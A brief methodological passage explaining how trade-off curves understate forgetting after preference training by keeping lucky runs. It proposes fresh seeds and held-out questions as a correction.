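Even with equal tuning budgets, a trade-off curve makes forgetting look smaller than it is, because it keeps the runs with the least measured forgetting for a given gain, and some of those were lucky. Suppose ten runs have the same gain and an expected forgetting of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The lowest measured forgetting among the ten will average −0.3 points, as if preference training had improved the old abilities.

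Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through several good runs, which makes the result less dependent on any single run. But they used only runs near the best trade-off, so the curve is still biased towards lucky runs.

A team can correct for this by choosing the settings on one set of questions, then training new models at those settings with new seeds and testing them on different questions. The new seeds are necessary because a model that forgot little thanks to a lucky seed will do well on new questions too. The curve should show only the results of the new runs, even if some are worse than the results from settings the team rejected.
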